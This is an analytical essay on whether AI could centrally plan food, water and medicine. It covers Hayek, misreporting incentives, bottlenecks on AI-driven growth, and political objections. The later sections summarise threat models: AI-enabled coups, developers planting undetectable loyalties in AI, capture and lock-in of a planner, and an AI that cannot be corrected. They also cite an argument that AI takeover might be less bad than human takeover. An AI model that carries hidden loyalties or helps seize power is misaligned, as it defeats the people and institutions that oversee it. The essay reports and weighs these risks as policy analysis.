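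Megger goes further and argues that economic problems are not computable at all. He draws on the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that human judgment does not follow an algorithm. This argument is weak because few people accept Penrose's view, and because a planner only has to predict behaviour well enough to send roughly the right amount of grain, not reproduce anyone's reasoning. Megger himself grants that much human activity is predictable. His better point is that records of past purchases do not include products nobody has invented yet. Gmeiner and Harper add that a planning system needs some way to detect departures from the plan, and trying something new would look like a departure.

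Markets also waste a lot. Gmeiner and Harper cite estimates that about 40 percent of new consumer products fail, and only half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. They think markets do better mainly because losses force failing businesses to close quickly, and any planner would need a substitute for that.

### False reports and the ratchet effect

A planner has to compute a plan, collect the facts for it and get people to report those facts truthfully. People on both sides of the debate often treat these as one task. Computing the plan is now largely manageable, and sensors can collect some of the facts, but neither computing power nor sensors give managers a reason to report truthfully.

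A hypothetical farm grows 100 tonnes of grain in an ordinary year and has a quota of 100 tonnes. The manager earns $10 for each tonne above the quota and pays $10 for each tonne below it. Whenever a harvest exceeds the quota, the planner raises the quota to match and never lowers it again. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Good rain brings a harvest of 120 tonnes this year, and the next four harvests are ordinary.

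| What the manager does | This year | Next four years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the full 120 tonnes | +$200 | −$800 | −$600 |
| Reports 100 tonnes | $0 | $0 | $0, plus 20 hidden tonnes |

Honesty would cost the manager $600, so the manager reports 100 tonnes and hides the rest.

Suppose ten farms each grow 120 tonnes and report 100. The planner's records show 1,000 tonnes, although 1,200 exist. The records would be the same if each farm had grown only 100 tonnes, so an algorithm that uses only those records cannot detect the hidden harvest, however much it is improved. If the districts need 1,150 tonnes, the planner will cut rations or import 150 tonnes while 200 tonnes sit in barns.

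A more suspicious planner could add 20 percent to every report, but it would then demand 120 tonnes from a farm that grew 100 and reported it honestly. Managers who learned of the correction would report a 100-tonne harvest as about 83 tonnes, so that the corrected figure came to 100. Different rewards can lead people to exaggerate instead, as Chinese officials did when reporting harvests during the famine that began in 1959.

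Gmeiner and Harper expect people at every level of an AI-planned economy to manipulate data, because it would be one of the few ways left to get ahead. They compare this to motorists putting a mannequin in the passenger seat to use the carpool lane. A false figure from one factory would also distort the plans for others, because its output is their input. Gmeiner and Harper recommend letting an AI make only small changes in each period, partly because of such errors and partly because no planner can reliably predict the rest of the world. This limit would give up much of the speed that supporters promise.

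In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. Suppose a farm manager forecasts the harvest and earns $10 for each tonne forecast, plus $5 for each tonne delivered above the forecast, minus $15 for each tonne below it. A manager who expects and delivers 120 tonnes earns $1,200 by forecasting 120, but only $1,100 by forecasting 100 or 140. Soviet planners tried bonus formulas of this kind in the 1970s.

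The rule works only if the black market pays no more than $10 a tonne. Otherwise the manager would earn more by forecasting 100 tonnes, delivering 100 and selling the other 20 there. The planner also has to keep to the rate it promised. An honest manager earns $200 more this year than one who forecasts and delivers 100 tonnes, but if the planner responds by cutting the rate to $8, two ordinary harvests will cost the manager $400. Private employers who cut piece rates when workers speed up face the same distrust. A single planner would probably find it harder to win trust, because its managers would have no rival employer to go to and perhaps no court to enforce the promise.

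### What an AI can learn without asking

A satellite would help with the ten farms. If it can measure a harvest to within 10 percent, it will estimate a 120-tonne harvest at between 108 and 132 tonnes, so a report of 100 tonnes will look false. No algorithm could detect the underreporting from the reports alone. But the satellite can't show what a farm could have grown, so a manager who fears a higher quota can still plant less or work less hard.

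In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the strongest case that AI weakens Hayek's argument. They think AI can turn much tacit know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, by learning from transcripts of skilled workers, recordings of their eye movements and sensor data from vehicle fleets. It can also take in far more information at once than a human manager.

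Their model compares two ways of running something like a chain of cafés. Either headquarters owns the assets or the local managers do. If the managers' knowledge cannot leave the café, the model gives Hayek's result, and the managers should own the assets. If the knowledge can move and the cafés are alike, central ownership is certain to do better when

λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

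Here *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number headquarters can track. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of extra effort and investment, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could achieve alone. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to be about 6 if headquarters can track only 20 cafés, but just over 1.2 if AI lets it track all 100.

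Companies were centralizing decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and its central buyers decided what each store would stock. Supporters of planning often point out that Walmart is larger than many national economies.

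Mises had answered this kind of argument in 1920. He wrote that a branch of a large firm can keep meaningful accounts because it uses prices from the market outside the firm. Walmart knows what diesel and drivers cost because other firms also want them, and it learns from customers who can shop elsewhere. Its record is good evidence that one centre can manage deliveries across a continent, as a food-aid planner would have to, but poor evidence that the centre could decide how to divide diesel between shops and hospitals.

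Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that AI does worse in rare situations that have left little data, and that people on the spot may have an advantage in turbulent times. Floods, famines and epidemics are such times, so this exception covers much of what a planner for hunger and disease would face. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

In a June 2023 article for Project Syndicate, Daron Acemoglu agrees with Hayek that an economy mostly has to adapt to change, which means creating new information as well as processing what exists. He doubts that even an all-powerful language model could do this from the centre. He also notes that ignorance does not explain every disaster of central planning. Stalin had enough information during the famine that killed five million Ukrainians, and used it to take more grain.

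Acemoglu thinks AI affects this argument by changing markets themselves. Hayek's defence of markets depends on many people acting on their own information. Acemoglu worries that a few companies, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, are now centralising information, and that much of humanity could get its information from the same model. He concludes that keeping decisions decentralised may require regulation, which people have often used Hayek's arguments to oppose.

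### How electricity grids get their data

An American grid operator schedules power stations with an algorithm that gets many of its facts from the owners' bids. Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts for an hour. A wind farm offers 30 megawatts at $0, gas plant A offers 50 at its production cost of $40 a megawatt-hour, and gas plant B offers 50 at $70. The operator takes all the wind, all of A's power and 20 megawatts from B, and pays all three $70 a megawatt-hour, the price of the last plant it needs. That $70 is also the shadow price of power. It may reflect something only B's engineers know, such as a worn turbine that is expensive to run on a hot afternoon.

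Plant A gains nothing by exaggerating its costs. If it asked for $75, the operator would use all of B first, and A's profit for the hour would fall from $1,500 to $700. But the city can't do without Plant B, so B could ask for $150 and still sell 20 megawatts. Competition discourages only A from exaggerating, so American grid operators also use independent monitors and limits on offers.

A planner that owned every plant could run the same algorithm, but it would have to ask its own managers about the turbine, and they would have the same reasons as the farm manager to distort the answer. The grid is therefore much better evidence for a planner that takes bids from separate owners than for one that replaces them. The free-market energy blog MasterResource objects even to that arrangement, calling these grid markets central planning with a knowledge problem of their own.

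The low-voltage networks that run from substations to homes show that sensors alone may not give a planner the knowledge it needs. *Energy Pod Log #3* (Pedretti, 2026) summarises an interview with the head of a company that works on these networks. They make up more than 90 percent of the grid's length and are full of instruments, yet their operators mostly can't see in real time what is happening on them. The company has an interest in saying so, but the gap between having readings and understanding them is common.

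### Legibility

Hayek worried about what statistics leave out. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how governments change the places they rule so that statistics miss less. He called the goal legibility, meaning that officials far away can count, map and compare what they govern. Fixed surnames, standard weights and land registers all make a society more legible, and modern states could hardly tax or vaccinate people without such tools.

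Scott's best-known example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters who wanted a predictable supply of timber replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, usually spruce or pine. The new trees were easy to count and at first grew well. But the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and insects that kept the soil healthy, because none of these appeared in the timber accounts. Later plantings grew badly, and the damage took about a century to become clear.

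An AI that plans food could repeat this mistake. Fields with one registered variety of maize are easier to measure by satellite than a hillside where a family grows beans, squash and three kinds of maize together, so a planner might push farmers towards the single variety. The family may have chosen the mixture because some part of it survives a dry year. But AI can read photographs, free text and irregular maps that a clerk with a ledger could not have used, so it may need to simplify less than earlier states did. That would protect the mixed planting only if the planner's objective gave some weight to surviving a dry year.

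A commenter on a Cosmos Institute essay suggests that Scott is a better guide to AI planning than Hayek. The commenter argues that planning everything may be impossible, but that states with machine vision, sensor networks and language models could plan far more than they do now, and could do serious damage. By the same reasoning, partial planning could also do good. Sending cereal to people who have none takes much less knowledge than running the economy that feeds everyone else, and a planner could do it roughly right with survey data, satellite images and an honest count of the grain in store.

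## The case that better decisions are not the main shortage

In the food-aid example, which has eight trucks and 100 loads of grain, a careless dispatcher might serve the mountains first and feed only 30,000 people. The plan that feeds the most people reaches 90,000, so better decisions can triple the number who eat. Once that plan is in use, a smarter dispatcher can't feed anyone else, but a ninth truck would feed about 3,750 more people.

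Some people who expect a great deal from AI think that reducing hunger and disease depends more on having additional resources than on allocating them better. They expect the gains to come from inventions, such as better vaccines and crops, and from millions of people each using AI in their own work. They also think the slowest necessary step, such as running a clinical trial or building a road, will limit how quickly those gains arrive.

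### Marginal returns to intelligence

A marginal return is what one more worker or one more acre adds when everything else stays the same. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that the head of the AI company Anthropic published in October 2024, applies this idea to intelligence. Hiring pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes, and extra intelligence may do just as little for a task that is short of something else. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He still expects five things to limit it, and all five affect food, water or disease:

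- The outside world moves at its own speed. Maize takes about three months or more to ripen, so a breeder who has to see how one generation copes with drought before crossing the next must wait a season each time.
- Data may be missing. Reasoning alone can't fill the gaps in WHO's records of what people die from.
- Some systems are too complex to predict far ahead. If the errors in a rain forecast double every two days, halving today's error gives the operator of a dam only two more days of warning.
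- People impose constraints. Parents may refuse a vaccine, and a regulator may require years of trials.
- Physical laws allow no exceptions. Lifting a cubic metre of water 100 metres takes at least 0.27 kilowatt-hours, whoever designs the pump.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but he thinks most of them will loosen over time as AI finds ways around them. For example, an AI might develop a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, or help improve the clinical trial system.

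### Fast medicine, slower economies

Amodei forecasts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. This delay suggests a shortage of ideas, which AI could relieve. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones.

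Clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug that works four times as well needs about a sixteenth as many. Amodei points out that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

An invention can also let the same staff protect more people than any delivery plan could. Current malaria vaccines take four doses, so nurses who can give four million injections a year can fully vaccinate one million children. An effective one-dose vaccine would let them protect four million. Amodei guesses that about half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

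Amodei is less confident about economic growth, where corruption, weak institutions and people's habits matter more. He is "somewhat skeptical" that an AI could solve the calculation problem, and thinks governments should not hand it their economic policy even if it could. He suspects an economy resembles a chaotic system, which people have to manage mostly in a decentralised way. Because he runs a company that sells AI, his doubts probably deserve more weight than his hopes.

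Amodei does see a use for some central decisions. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century, when their planners used a few policies, such as promoting exports, and left most of the economy alone. He thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or beat that record. This is hard to reconcile with his view that governments should keep control of economic policy, unless the AI ministers only advise. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world, half from these central decisions and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa's income of about $2,000 a person would reach roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, before allowing for population growth.

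His example of technology that spread without a plan is the mobile phone, which reached most of sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets. Baily, Byrne and colleagues' (2026) review of AI and productivity explains why this kind of spread can matter for decades. Many inventions raise productivity growth only until everyone who wants them has them. The effect lasts longer for a general-purpose technology, which people adopt widely, keep improving and build further inventions on, and for an invention that makes research itself more efficient. Separate users also avoid much of Hayek's difficulty, because the storekeeper who knows which sacks are damp can ask an AI what to do about them without sending that knowledge to a ministry.

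In his 2026 essays, Amodei is more confident about growth but no keener on central control. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he called a much faster growth rate "almost guaranteed". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he repeated Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need, and worried that it was unsafe to entrust AI fully to either governments or companies. He also noted that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in America or Europe, and warned that a surge of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm the system unless governments reformed it.

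In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he still thought AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, he said there were only "early results" so far and that experiments and trials would still take time.

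### A ceiling on output

Economists call two inputs complements when each is worth more if there is plenty of the other, as with trucks and good dispatching. A simple formula shows what follows:

*Y* = 2*IK* / (*I* + *K*)

Here *Y* is output, *I* is intelligence and *K* is physical capacity, which includes trucks, pumps, clinics and the hands of nurses. All three start at 1. If *K* stays at 1 while intelligence grows, the results are:

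| Intelligence (*I*) | Output (*Y*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| No limit | approaches 2 |

The first tenfold increase in intelligence (*I*) raises output by 82 percent, and the next tenfold increase adds only 9 percent. When *I* is 10, a small addition to physical capacity, such as trucks, raises output 100 times as much as an equal addition to intelligence.

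The formula is a special case of the one in Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings paper by a neuroscientist and an economist:

*Y* = [τ*K*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ measures how much physical capacity matters, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The simple version sets τ to one half and ρ to −1. Any negative ρ puts a ceiling on output, and the height of that ceiling depends on both values. With ρ still at −1, output can rise by at most a quarter if the physical weight is 0.8, and at most fivefold if it is 0.2. Kording and Marinescu use a slightly higher ρ in their main case, about −0.67, which with equal weights puts the ceiling at about 2.8 times the starting output. If ρ is positive, the inputs are substitutes and there is no ceiling.

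The argument depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu took their value from studies of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines. They also cite the small gains from early chatbots, which saved American workers about 1.4 percent of their time in late 2024, but those gains are weak evidence about AI that can complete whole projects.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar mathematics to research. In his main example, machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending. If those machines became infinitely good at their present tasks, research would go only 2.25 times as fast, because people would still have to do the rest. The result changes when AI takes over people's tasks as well. If people keep a share *h* of the research tasks they do now, and machines are infinitely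 good at everything else, the most that research can speed up is

1 / (⅔*h*)²

When AI takes over a quarter of people's tasks, *h* is 0.75 and the limit is 4 times the present speed. The limit rises to 9 times at half the tasks and 225 times at nine tenths. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. His example uses the bottleneck strength estimated for the median scientific field, but that estimate comes from differences between the people on research teams, not between machines.

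Jones adds that faster vaccine research helps only as much as later, slower steps such as manufacturing and delivery allow. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American policy group EIG, similarly argues that a world with many more new ideas would still face barriers to implementing them.

An aid agency short of trucks usually knows that it needs more, but lacks someone willing to pay for them or give them up. A supporter of a single planner could reply that the world already has plenty of trucks, and that a planner could requisition them for food aid. That could end the shortage, but it would depend on the planner's authority more than its intelligence, because a fairly stupid planner with the same authority could give the same order.

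### When AI builds the pumps

The ceiling of 2 applies only while *K* stays at 1, and AI can help design and build the physical capacity that *K* measures. When intelligence is abundant, output is close to 2*K*, so it grows about as fast as physical capacity does. Estimates of how fast that capacity could grow differ enormously.

*The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, predicts that the first gains will come from people working under AI direction. The group roughly guesses that individual workers would become twice as productive, better-run organisations would triple output, and twice as many people would do manual work. Together these would raise physical output about tenfold. If the guess about organisations is even half right, better decisions would get much more out of the same machines, so they are scarcer than the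 simple formula implies.

Robots would come next. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the American government's tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow, and finds that its physical output would double about every year. For comparison, the amount of capital in use in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1987 to 2024. With the simple formula, the growth rate of *K* makes this much difference after five years:

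| Growth of physical capacity | *K* after five years | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 percent a year | 1.18 | 2.4 |
| Doubles every four years | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Doubles every year | 32 | 64 |

The last row begins only once the economy is fully automated. Until then, a port or a power line that still depends on scarce human labour can delay everything else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites earlier work on growth for the general rule that fast progress in some tasks can't sustain growth while other essential tasks lag. Forethought also expects that even after engineers perfect a humanoid robot, factories will need years to produce millions. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, but the decline has slowed considerably and has not kept pace with the fall in computing prices. Doubling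 the number of robots in American factories also would not install water pumps in villages in Niger.

Very high intelligence is also worth more if it can expand physical capacity. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei does expect AI to improve itself, but thinks diminishing returns will make the effect smaller than people imagine. He is right if physical capacity stays fixed, since raising *I* from 10 to 1,000 then increases output by only about 10 percent. The objection is much stronger if the extra intelligence goes into building robots and factories faster. AI research may also hit its own bottlenecks, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses shortages of human labour, computing power and data.

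### Measuring how fast the ceiling moves

Forethought suggests watching how long the number of robots takes to double once robots do most of the work of making more. A doubling time of one year would support the prediction of an industrial explosion, while ten years would mean that physical capacity still limits growth. In medicine, the useful measure is how long a promising drug takes to be approved. If AI doubles the number of candidates while approvals stay flat, the shortage is in trials and regulators.

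Jones proposes a more detailed method: list every task in a research field, measure whether AI or people do each one more cheaply, and vary the inputs to see how much the slow tasks hold back the rest. Researchers have divided the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks, but nobody seems to have done the same for developing a malaria vaccine.

An aid agency could test this argument by giving some districts an AI dispatcher, some twice the trucks, some both and some neither. Suppose the AI raises *I* from 1 to 10. The simple formula predicts 1.82 times the usual deliveries with the AI alone, 1.33 times with the extra trucks alone and 3.33 times with both, which is more than the 2.42 from multiplying the two separate gains. A combined result above the product of the separate gains would show that planning and trucks are complements, while a result below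 it would show that a good enough planner can partly make up for missing trucks.

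## The case against giving one system the power, however well it plans

Some critics would refuse to give an AI planner authority over a whole society even if it had honest figures and all the trucks it needed, tried to feed everyone, and got a full ration to every family each month. They object to people being under the planner's authority, which better planning would not change. Their three arguments concern freedom, legitimacy and control of the planner, and a person can accept one without the other two.

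### Freedom under a kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit considers an enslaved person whose master is kind. The master gives no beatings and few orders. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, this person is free. Pettit thinks that is plainly wrong, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the enslaved person has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit calls this domination, which means that one party can interfere in another's choices without the other having any control over it. Applied to a planner, the argument runs:

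1. People are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, whether or not anyone uses that power.
2. A planner that decides who gets food, water and medicine, and that nobody may refuse or overrule, has such power.
3. So people who live under it are unfree, even if it never misses a delivery.

Pettit thinks a law interferes with people without dominating them if they can contest it and share in controlling it. One of his tests is whether people who lose out can see their loss as tough luck. If a mountain village loses a third of its ration under a rule that the villagers could challenge in court and vote to change, they can reasonably call it tough luck. If nobody can question the cut, the villagers can only hope for a larger ration next month. They might also start guessing what an AI planner rewards, and avoid growing the wrong crop or being seen with people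 who complain, even though an AI has no moods to flatter.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that the likelihood of interference is what matters. A farmer who loses the harvest to drought one year in ten may have more real choices under a planner that fails one year in a thousand. This is a good reply if someone knows the odds, but no AI has ever run a society, so nobody has a record to estimate them from.

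It's also unclear whether an AI can dominate anyone. On Pettit's account, only agents can dominate people, so a drought can't. A planner that mechanically follows a fixed rule might be more like a drought than an agent. But somebody can usually rewrite the rule, and that person would then be the one dominating people.

### Decisions nobody can follow

John Danaher, a legal philosopher, uses the word "algocracy" for government that relies on algorithms to make or shape its decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that even a public decision with good results is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in making it and understand the reasons for it. People often can't follow the algorithms that would help governments most, so as governments rely on them more, decisions may get better but become less legitimate.

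Danaher modelled this on David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Estlund's reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but says this does not give them authority over everyone else.

In the example with two depots and three districts, anyone can check by hand why district 3 bears the whole shortage. Nobody could check the arithmetic for 12 million goods, but the villagers may not need to, because they could still dispute a reason such as "your district gets less because deliveries there cost more, and parliament set no minimum share". So Danaher's argument is fairly weak against a planner whose objective and constraints are public. It is much stronger against a model trained on millions of records to predict which families are in need, since there may be no short and truthful explanation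 of why it left out a particular family.

Danaher says people could refuse to use such systems and give up their benefits, or they could adapt by having humans review the decisions or by using technology of their own to keep up. He doubts that either response would work without sacrificing other things people value. His pessimism about adapting looks somewhat dated, because a village council can now ask its own AI to check the planner's reasons. The council would then be trusting one system to check another, but people already rely on lawyers and journalists in a similar way. Few citizens could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, so it seems too strict to require that everyone can follow a decision. Requiring that some independent people can follow it seems reasonable.

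### Who controls the planner

Somebody can change the planner's objective, and that person decides what everyone eats. Ambitious people will compete for the position, and whoever wins it can use the planner to keep it, by feeding supporters well and making life hard for opponents. Officials in the Chinese province of Henan did something similar in 2022, when they used COVID health codes to stop bank depositors from protesting.

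*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might use AI to seize power. In the past, a coup needed soldiers, police and clerks, and could fail if enough of them refused to take part. AI that does their work removes this check. The paper warns about leaders who openly make a state's AI systems loyal to themselves, developers who build in a loyalty that nobody else can detect, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable AI.

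Someone who controlled a food planner could take food from people without using military force. In the food-aid example, one constraint guarantees food for 40 percent of each district. Deleting it takes food from 6,000 people in the mountains but raises the total number fed from 72,000 to 90,000, so the person who deleted it could present the change as an improvement.

Power can also shift without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, do the work and serve in the army, so a government that treats them badly enough faces strikes, tax evasion and desertion. If people's work provides 90 percent of a government's income and half of them strike, the government loses 45 percent of its income. If machines later provide 95 percent, the same strike costs it only 2.5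 percent. The strikers would also depend on the government's planner for food and water, so they could hold out for only days against a government that could last for years. People could still vote, but they would have little to bargain with if someone ignored the result. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

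Norway shows that oil money doesn't always have this effect, although it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. A planner built today would also depend on human drivers, nurses and electricians. In 1972 Chile's truck owners could threaten the government because food didn't move without them. Their strike would have mattered much less if the trucks had driven themselves, so this danger grows as more of this work is automated.

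Lock-in makes either route far more serious. Tyrannies have usually ended because the ruler died, the army changed sides or another country stepped in. An AI does not grow old, machines that replace soldiers may not change sides, and a planner for the whole world would leave no other country to step in.

A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether people can take back a captured planner. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone with bad intentions captures it. If people take five years on average to get it back, the planner will be under bad control for about one year in 21. If they can never get it back, the chance that they have lost it is about 39 percent after 50 years and 63 percent after a century. The 1 percent is invented, but any steady risk of permanent capture eventually adds up to near certainty. The planner's good intentions don't help much, because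 whoever captures it can replace them.

### What can be said for the planner

One reply is that people already live under powers they never chose. In 1748 David Hume mocked the idea that poor peasants consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea. The philosopher Thomas Simpson adds that any large enough group of neighbours could band together and overpower any individual, so nobody is completely free in Pettit's sense.

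This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that existing arrangements rest on consent. It also shows that domination comes in degrees, but the degree matters here. A person who has quarrelled with an employer can look for another one, sue, or ask a cousin for help. Under a single planner, all of these options might depend on the same system. Some people already have nowhere else to turn, such as a tenant whose landlord also owns the only well. A planner with a working appeals process would leave that tenant freer than before.

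Another reply is that hunger is itself a form of unfreedom. A mother who can't feed her children will accept almost any terms from a moneylender or an employer. Pettit would agree, and has defended a basic income partly because poverty exposes people to domination. But the mother is free only if she knows the food will come whatever she does or says. A legal right to food would give her that security, whereas a planner that can stop the food at will would have far more power over her than the moneylender did. The reply therefore strongly supports guaranteed food but gives little support to an unaccountable planner. It gives even less if Amartya Sen is right that governments which face elections and a free press prevent famines.

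Some AI safety writers argue that secure and absolute control by one person might be better than most people expect. They think past rulers did harm largely because those rulers needed other people's labour, feared their rivals and listened to frightened advisers. A Soviet regional party chief once promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, and did so by slaughtering animals the region needed for later years. A ruler with an obedient, honest and superhuman AI would face none of these pressures. Making everyone rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing, and a moderately decent person might become kinder over decades of safety.

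Their opponents point to King Leopold II, who treated Belgians tolerably and the Congolese atrociously at the same time. This suggests that cruelty depends more on the difference in power than on the ruler's character. They also doubt that a ruler would keep an honest adviser, since rulers tend to prefer advisers who agree with them. And they suspect that comfort would produce complacency instead of moral growth.

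No ruler has ever been completely secure, so the optimists are right that history is an imperfect guide, but they also have no direct evidence that security makes rulers kind. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that people willing to seize power are probably less moral than average and more likely to be vengeful or sadistic. It tentatively concludes that a takeover by AI might be less bad, because developers train AI to be kind, though it notes a risk that future training will reward getting tasks done much more than kindness. At least one of the optimists puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome under a human ruler at 1 to 10 percent, which is very high for something nobody could undo.

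The same writers also argue that the alternative is worse. If millions of people had AI that could invent new weapons, one of them might use it to kill on a huge scale, and preventing this might require surveillance of everyone. That could be a good reason to restrict the most dangerous AI, but it has little to do with food or water, because letting fifty districts each plan their own grain deliveries doesn't give anybody a weapon.

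### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than any other country in giving an AI a formal office. Its government launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use online public services. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet. EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, gives Diella's title as State Minister for Artificial Intelligence, overseeing public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services.

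Rama promised tenders that would be "100% free of corruption", with Diella assessing each bid independently, according to *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a notice from the American law firm Akin Gump. The avatar's scripted line "I have no personal ambition or interests either", quoted by Global Finance, summarizes the case for an incorruptible official.

Rama is by law directly responsible for Diella, under Article 3 of the president's decree that appointed him prime minister, Tirana Times reported. The opposition boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament after a 25-minute session. Opposition members feared that the government would use Diella to hide corruption but did not explain how, according to Fortune (2025).

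Diella does not seem to have decided any tenders. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the European Movement in Albania, Brojka (2026) understands that the state information agency, AKSHI, will buy a different AI system for that work. Brojka describes the announcement as political communication that bordered on public relations. A 2024 change to the procurement law allows AI to help draft requests for bids, run electronic auctions, handle complaints and monitor contracts, but it doesn't specify who is liable for errors or how anyone will monitor the AI. Albania had not adopted an AI strategy by May 2026. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* notes that the government had not published details of how Diella's software would work.

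Rama has given differing accounts of who decides. 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* ("AI will be a game changer") reports him telling a peace forum in Paris that the aim was procurement done entirely by AI. In Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*, he says most of the process will not involve humans, but the relevant committees will always make the final decision. He also promises that Diella will be auditable and traceable at every step, though no completed audit appears to be public.

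Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella. They accuse its director and deputy director of breaking procurement rules and working with a criminal group, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere* ("Hostage-taking and bribes in wine boxes"), which summarises an August 2026 investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors also allege that officials took bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Seizure orders cover more than €40 million in property and money. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and none of the accused had gone to trial by August 2026.

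The case has since widened. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) covered the arrest that month of a businessman. Prosecutors accuse him of helping to create the group, according to Politiko. In November, Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reported that a former head of the state intelligence service faced charges of corruption and money laundering. Between these two events, Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), which is a much more modest aim than tenders completely free of corruption.

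Nobody has tried using an AI to judge bids in Albania, so none of this shows that it would do so badly. But one allegation suggests that an incorruptible evaluator might not be enough. Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 members of the group kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The amended law lets AI freeze a tender when someone complains and unfreeze it once the complaint is resolved. Even an incorruptible AI that followed this rule might restart a rigged tender as soon as a frightened bidder withdrew the complaint. Brojka adds that an AI trained on past tenders could learn to favour the firms that had won them corruptly, and would make the results look respectable.

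A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that AI ministers could become scapegoats for unpopular decisions. Albania's decree reduces that risk on paper by making Rama responsible for Diella. But Rama also leads the government whose purchases Diella is supposed to watch.

### Could people still remove it?

Defenders of a planner usually accept that it would need safeguards, most commonly appeal, audit, removal and expiry dates. Each of these needs more than a legal provision to work.

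An appeal has to go to a person who can overrule the planner, and food has to keep coming while the appeal is open. The number of staff needed is manageable. If 10 million households each receive a decision every month and one in 200 households appeals, there are 50,000 appeals a month. An officer who decides ten a day can handle about 200 a month, so 250 officers would be enough. But appeals only correct individual mistakes. If the rule itself is unfair, officers who apply it correctly will reject thousands of people's appeals, and only a legislature or a court can help those people.

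An audit needs information that the planner doesn't supply, so some auditors have to go to the depots and weigh the grain. Others have to test the AI for hidden loyalties, which is harder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup. But an AI that nobody can order to break the constitution may also be impossible to correct when it misreads the constitution.

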